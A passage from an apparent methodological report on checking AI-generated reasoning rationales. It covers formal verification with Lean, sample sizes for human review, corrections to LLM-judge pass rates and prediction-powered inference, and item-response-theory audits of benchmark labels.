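4. The system flags the step if it contradicts earlier statements, still lacks support, or cannot be translated.

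For example, "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" follows from Charlie's birth in 2005 only after the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Such premises are almost always needed. Without step 3, at most 3.3 percent of the rationales passed on any dataset.

The table shows how many rationales passed the full check with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model. The last column is calculated from the overall accuracy on each dataset.

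| Dataset | Rationales that passed | Right answers among these | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (US tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

The check covers less than half of the rationales on the logic puzzles and less than a sixth on tax law. Between 6 and 16 percent of the rationales that passed had wrong answers. Passing is a useful sign that the answer is right on ProofWriter, but a very weak one on BioASQ, where the rationales that failed had right answers almost as often.

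These error rates are for final answers, so they don't show how many of the passing rationales contain a false step. The weak point is the added premises. Feng and colleagues used a model to rate them, and it rated 84 to 96 percent as supported or acceptable, depending on the dataset and the kind of premise. If a rationale needs five premises and each has a 90 percent chance of being acceptable, all five will be acceptable only 59 percent of the time. The solver would certify the Ecuador rationale if the system accepted "Machu Picchu is in Ecuador" as common sense. But VeriCoT lists its premises, so a reader can find that claim without checking the logic around it.

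### What a proof checker certifies

Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, gives a stronger guarantee. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the formal assumptions, though the formal statement may differ from the original question.

Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even, and a model translates this as "for every odd number *n*, *n* + *n* is even". Lean will accept a proof of the translation, but that proof covers only the case where the two numbers are equal. A translation can also include contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion follows from them, so Lean will accept a proof of it.

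Checking a rationale requires more than checking a theorem, because a model might prove the right statement by a different argument. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) therefore uses three separate tests. Lean checks the proof, and a language model judges whether the formal theorem means the same as the original and whether the formal proof follows the same logical steps. Another test is to change one number in the original problem and see whether the translation changes too, which it would not if the model were reproducing a familiar theorem from memory.

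*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in checking students' proofs. A model that translates a flawed argument into Lean may silently repair it, so that Lean accepts reasoning the student never wrote. LeanSide translates each formal step back into ordinary language and displays it beside the original so the student can compare them. It accepts any assumption a student introduces, so a person still has to decide whether the problem allows it.

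*HERMES* (2025) automates the comparison by having a model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and judge whether the translation is equivalent to the original. This should catch obvious changes of meaning, but a model that misreads "two odd numbers" the first time may miss the same difference when comparing.

Translation also fails often. *Safe* (2025) translated 43,652 steps from math solutions into Lean, and 30,809 of the resulting statements, or 71 percent, were valid. GPT-4o-mini judged that 80.9 percent of the valid statements kept the original meaning. By these figures, about 57 percent of the steps became usable formal statements, before any attempt to prove them. If failures were independent, only about 1 percent of eight-step solutions would have a usable translation of every step. *Safe* therefore combines the results from all the steps into a score instead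 of rejecting a solution just because one step has no proof. This makes the check usable on more solutions, but the score no longer carries Lean's guarantee.

Newer models may translate much more reliably, but someone still has to check their translations. For *MathAdv* (2026), a benchmark for theorem provers, both a second language model and a human expert compared each formal statement with the original problem. The expert only had to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than its proof.

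## Human validation: whom to ask, how many items, and how to correct the score

People have to read some of the rationales in a set to find out how many are invalid or how often an automatic checker misjudges them. A small random sample is often enough if they judge it carefully.

### Drawing and reviewing a sample

Suppose that a developer has 10,000 rationales that passed a correctness filter and wants to know how many are valid. A sound review would go like this:

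1. Divide the rationales by domain and difficulty, and draw a random sample from each group. A single sample from the whole pool might contain too few hard questions to say anything about them.
2. Remove any sign of who or what wrote each rationale, and hide the verdicts of model judges, so that reviewers can't defer to a source they trust.
3. Have two people who could solve the problems themselves judge every step independently. They should also note missing steps.
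4. Let the reviewers discuss the items on which they disagree, and have a third expert decide the rest. Keep the original verdicts.
5. Publish the number of items from each group, the agreement before discussion, and the final labels.

To estimate the invalid rate for the whole pool, the developer has to weight each group's rate by its share of the pool. Suppose 9,000 of the rationales are for easy questions and 1,000 are for hard ones, and the developer reviews 100 of each and finds 2 invalid easy ones and 30 invalid hard ones. The plain average is 16 percent invalid, but the estimate for the whole pool is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 percent. For someone who plans to use only the hard questions, the relevant estimate is 30 percent.

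### The review of FinTradeBench

*FinTradeBench*, a financial reasoning benchmark, has one of the better-documented reviews. Models wrote candidate answers to 150 expert-written questions. For each question, a financial expert picked the best answer without knowing which model wrote it, and edited it where necessary. The developers then generated another 1,250 questions by varying the company or the year.

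The main experiments began with 450 questions, selected with a preference for those with good historical data. After 47 were removed because they were repetitive or lacked the necessary data, a financial expert compared each of the remaining 403 reference answers with the company filings and market data available at the date in the question.

| Expert's finding | Items (of 403) |
|---|---|
| Question is clear | 400 |
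| Reference answer is correct | 401 |
| Data fully supports the item | 399 |
| List of relevant financial indicators is adequate | 402 |
| Company and date match | 403 |
| Accepted into the final set | 400 |

The expert read every item, so there is no sampling error for these 403. But only one person read them, so there is no agreement figure and no way to tell how many errors a second expert would have found. The expert also judged whole answers instead of separate steps.

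The developers point out that the 99.3 percent acceptance rate does not apply to all 1,400 questions, because they had already screened the 403. A computer science PhD student checked the full set for gross failures, such as answers that were about the wrong company or broke off in the middle, and the developers regenerated 42 answers. A student without financial training could easily miss a plausible misreading of a balance sheet.

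The developers also tested their model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 48 responses that a human reviewer scored without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the models. Each response received four ratings from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings matched the reviewer's in 76.6 percent of cases and were within one point in 96.9 percent. Its relevance ratings were about 0.3 points too high. The responses came in 24 pairs. The reviewer preferred one response in 15 of the pairs, and the judge preferred the same one each time.

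### How many items to read

If a share *p* of the rationales is invalid, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no invalid ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 5 percent and *n* = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9 percent. If reviewers read 59 randomly chosen rationales and find them all valid, they can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of the pool are invalid. Ruling out a rate of 10 percent takes 29 rationales, all valid, and ruling out 1 percent takes 299. The required number hardly depends on the size of the pool, unless the pool is small.

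Researchers could therefore learn a good deal about the 1,000 *FinTradeBench* questions outside the final set by checking a random 59 of them. By the same formula, 15 matching preferences prove little, because even if the pairs were a random sample, the judge could still reverse the expert's preference up to 18 percent of the time.

One invalid rationale among the 59 raises the upper limit to 7.8 percent, and the reviewers would need 93 items in total, with only one invalid, to bring it back to 5 percent. They should choose the sample size in advance, because reviewers who keep reading until the result looks good will report too low a limit.

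The limit applies only to groups with enough items to test. If the 59 items cover six subjects, with about ten from each, finding no invalid rationales in one subject rules out only invalid rates above 26 percent for that subject.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every invalid rationale. The adults in Sun and colleagues' experiment noticed about three quarters of the planted flaws. If the reviewers do no better, 59 clean verdicts only show that the invalid rate is below about 6.7 percent, and they need 79 to show that it is below 5 percent.

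### Correcting a checker's pass rate

A developer may want to use a checker's verdicts on all 10,000 rationales and not just a small sample. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat such verdicts as the truth or adjust them by rules of thumb. But the share that a checker passes is usually different from the share that is valid. The relation, given in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), is

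pass rate = *v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × (1 − *r*),

where *v* is the valid share, *a* the share of valid rationales that the checker accepts, and *r* the share of invalid ones that it rejects. Solving for *v* gives

*v* = (pass rate + *r* − 1) / (*a* + *r* − 1).

Suppose the checker accepts 80 percent of all rationales, accepts 95 percent of the valid ones and rejects 60 percent of the invalid ones. Then the share of valid rationales is *v* = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73 percent. Out of 1,000 rationales, about 727 are valid, and the checker accepts 691 of them. It also accepts 109 of the 273 invalid ones, for a total of 800.

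The correction changes only the estimate. About 14 percent of the 800 rationales that passed are still invalid, and the formula doesn't identify which ones.

The result depends heavily on *r*, and estimating *r* requires human labels. If experts had estimated the 60 percent from only 50 invalid rationales, the true figure could plausibly be between 46 and 74 percent, and the corrected valid share between 63 and 78 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore calculates confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both the test data and the human-labelled data.

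Borrowing error rates from another dataset is even riskier. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used model judges to look for wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images. For images from sources other than ImageNet, the corrected share of wrong labels was 48 percent using error rates measured against human labels, but ranged from 42 to 87 percent using the judges' error rates on other image sets. In most of the non-ImageNet sources, the judges found about two thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator had identified, but in one source they found almost none.

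A developer should therefore measure *a* and *r* on the same kind of rationale as the ones being scored, and separately for each domain if the rates differ between domains. A corrected share below 0 or above 100 percent usually means that error rates taken from other data don't apply to these rationales, or that the sample was too small.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to combine many model labels with a few human ones without estimating *a* and *r* separately. The human labels measure how far off the model's labels are on average, and the method subtracts that error. Let *s* be 1 if an expert finds a rationale valid and 0 otherwise, and let *ŝ* be the checker's verdict on the same scale. With *N* rationales that only the checker has judged and *n* that both have judged, the basic estimate is

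(1/*N*) Σ *ŝ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*s* − *ŝ*),

where the first sum covers the *N* rationales and the second covers the *n*.

Suppose the checker passes 80 percent of 10,000 rationales. Experts read another 200, drawn at random from the same source, and find 146 valid (73 percent). The checker passes 162 of the same 200 (81 percent), which is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 80 − 8 = 72 percent.

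The human labels alone would have given 73 percent, so the combined estimate mostly improves precision. If the checker rejected 7 of the valid rationales in the sample and accepted 23 of the invalid ones, the margin of error falls from 6.2 points with human labels alone to 5.3 with the combined estimate.

A bad checker doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the checker's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. In the example, the best weight reduces the margin to 5.0 points with 200 human-labeled items, while human labels alone would require about 305 items to reach the same margin.

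The human-labelled items must be a random sample of the pool and must not have been used to train or tune the checker. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train the model and to correct it makes the model's errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. A developer who adjusts a checker's prompt until it does well on the 200 expert labels needs new labels for the correction.

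*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating how many human labels a study needs. Treating the model's labels as human labels leads researchers to plan samples that are too small.

### How much labelling a judge can save

Even a judge that agrees with experts 95 percent of the time may need its scores corrected. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that this level of agreement can allow a bias of 5 points in either direction, and that the bias can differ between models. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than 10 points apart.

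Correcting for the bias takes human labels, and Dorner and colleagues asked how many of these a judge can save. If *c* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', then no unbiased method that labels a random sample can make the human labels worth more than

1 / (1 − *c*²)

times their number, however many items the judge grades.

They then proved that *c*² is at most one half when the judge agrees with experts at least half of the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The factor is then at most 2, so using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half. This condition typically holds when an older model judges a newer and better one.

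The limit makes sense because a checker can easily agree with the experts when most rationales are valid. If 90 percent of a model's rationales are valid, a checker that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90 percent of the time but finds none of the invalid ones. Another checker might accept 93 percent of the valid rationales and reject 60 percent of the invalid ones. It also agrees with the experts about 90 percent of the time, but its *c*² is only 0.23, so it saves at most 23 percent of the labels.

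The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates, and reaches 4 if the judge makes half as many. In the example with 200 labels, 27 percent of the rationales were invalid and the checker was wrong on 15 percent, so the factor could have been as high as 3.6, but it was about 1.5.

The savings were also modest in Dorner and colleagues' experiments. On MMLU, the factor was often well below 2, and with ordinary right-or-wrong verdicts it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, it stayed below 2 for every model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little.

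These models are from 2024, but the proof doesn't depend on when a model was released. A judge can do better when checking is much easier than solving, which may be true for a rationale that comes with a trusted solution or can be run as code. The same mathematics applies to human judges, so if crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they grade, their labels are a poor substitute for experts' labels.

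### Testing whether a model can replace annotators

Prediction-powered inference keeps experts involved in every evaluation. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a test of whether a model can take over the labelling. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how well that person's label matches the labels of the others, and how well the model's label does.
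2. Count the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count in both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance ε for the cost of human work. They suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Repeat for each annotator, adjusting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

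The allowance, ε, can change the result. Suppose that on 100 rationales the model matches the other reviewers better than Anna does on 10, Anna matches them better on 15, and the two tie on 75. Counting ties for both, the model scores 85 percent and Anna 90. With ε = 0.2, the model significantly "beats" Anna (*t* = −3.0) despite its slightly lower score, but with ε = 0.1 it does not (*t* = −1.0). So passing means the model is good enough for its price, which may be too low a standard for a gold reference.

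Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed. Results also varied within a task. In labelling skin lesion images, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer should therefore test a checker separately on factual and logical errors, because it may be able to replace people on only one of them.

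None of the ten datasets is about whether reasoning is valid, and newer models may do better. The test also measures agreement with the other annotators rather than correctness, so a model that always gives the majority label gets a perfect score even when the majority is wrong.

### Directing experts to suspicious items

A random sample is an inefficient way to find errors to fix, since most of the items in it are fine. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the answers of many models to choose which items experts should read. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Here the test-takers are models, and the probability that a model with ability θ matches the answer key on an item is

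*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) · σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The lower limit *c* allows for guessing. The upper limit *d* is the chance that even an extremely strong model matches the key.

Stronger models match the answer key more often on sound items, but tend to match it less often on mislabelled ones because they give the true answer. Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice, with *d* fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flag the item if *d* = 0 fits better.

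In one flagged item from GSM8K, Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The answer key lists 150, apparently because the human-written solution has Nancy eating one apple a day. The right answer, 240, is not among the options in the multiple-choice version.

The researchers applied the method to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. It flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Of the flagged items, 81 percent were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95 percent of those with a single best answer were mislabelled. These rates rely on labels from GPT-5.4 because reading all the items by hand was impractical, but the researchers reviewed the most suspicious ones themselves.

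To estimate a benchmark's overall error rate, reviewers need to check a random sample of the unflagged items as well as the flagged ones, and weight the two error rates by group size. The 81 percent error rate among flagged items can't be applied to the rest, because the method picked those items for looking wrong. Counting only the confirmed errors gives too low a rate. About 708 of the 874 flagged items are bad, which is 3.7 percent of the benchmark. But a 3 percent error rate among the 18,290 unflagged items adds another 549, which brings the overall rate to about 6.6 percent and means that 44 percent of the bad items were never flagged.

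Some flagged items have correct keys. The method flagged six GPQA questions whose keys Land and Bikel assumed to be right because experts had written and checked them. On such questions, weak models may guess at random while strong ones choose the same plausible wrong option, which produces the same pattern as a mislabelled key. They therefore describe the result as "a review queue and not a relabeling". The method also needs many models. Of the 100 items it ranked as most suspicious, 98 percent were mislabelled when it used the full panel, but only 71 percent when it used seven models.

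The method has a more basic limit for rationales because it uses only the models' chosen answers. If a reference has the right answer but contains an invalid step, strong models will still match the key, so the method won't flag the item. Experts can use the method to clean up answer keys and preference labels, but they still have to check a sample of the reasoning.

### When the experts are wrong

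All these procedures treat expert judgement as the truth, but experts often disagree. Jiang and colleagues' two clinicians agreed on 81.6 percent of steps, and Dekoninck and colleagues' olympiad judges agreed on 90.4 percent of proofs. Agreement is lower on matters of preference. Calderon and colleagues report that pairs of experts agreed 66 percent of the time when comparing chatbot conversations for MT-Bench.

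If two reviewers err independently and equally often, agreement of 81.6 percent means that each is wrong about 10 percent of the time. That error rate could badly distort an estimate for data with few invalid steps. If 5 percent of steps are invalid, a single reviewer would mark 14 percent as invalid, and about two thirds of those would be false alarms. Two reviewers would both mark 5.0 percent as invalid, almost exactly the true share, and would disagree on another 18 percent. Adding a second reviewer and resolving disputes is therefore worthwhile, though it helps less with errors that both reviewers miss.

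Repeating the review may also give a different result. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, notes that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding new models becomes harder once the original experts are no longer available. Publishing each reviewer's verdicts and reasons would at least let later reviewers see where they disagree with the original ones.

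The right procedure is less clear when models understand the subject better than the available reviewers. In another GSM8K item that Land and Bikel flagged, James hires a carriage for four hours. The first hour is free, the second costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The human-written key is $75, based on $30 for each of the last two hours. Most models, including the strongest reasoning models, doubled the price each hour and answered $105. Both readings are defensible, but a reviewer who trusted the key would have marked $105 wrong.

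Reviewers can check reasoning that they could not have produced, because looking up a factual claim, rerunning a calculation, or judging whether one step follows from the last takes less skill than finding the solution. Models can help by flagging possible errors, as they did in the review of Humanity's Last Exam. To make reviewers less likely to simply defer to the model, they should record their own verdict before reading the possible errors it flagged, and change that verdict only for a reason they can state and check. The share of verdicts they change would also be useful to publish, because it gives a rough idea of how many errors the reviewers would have missed on their own.
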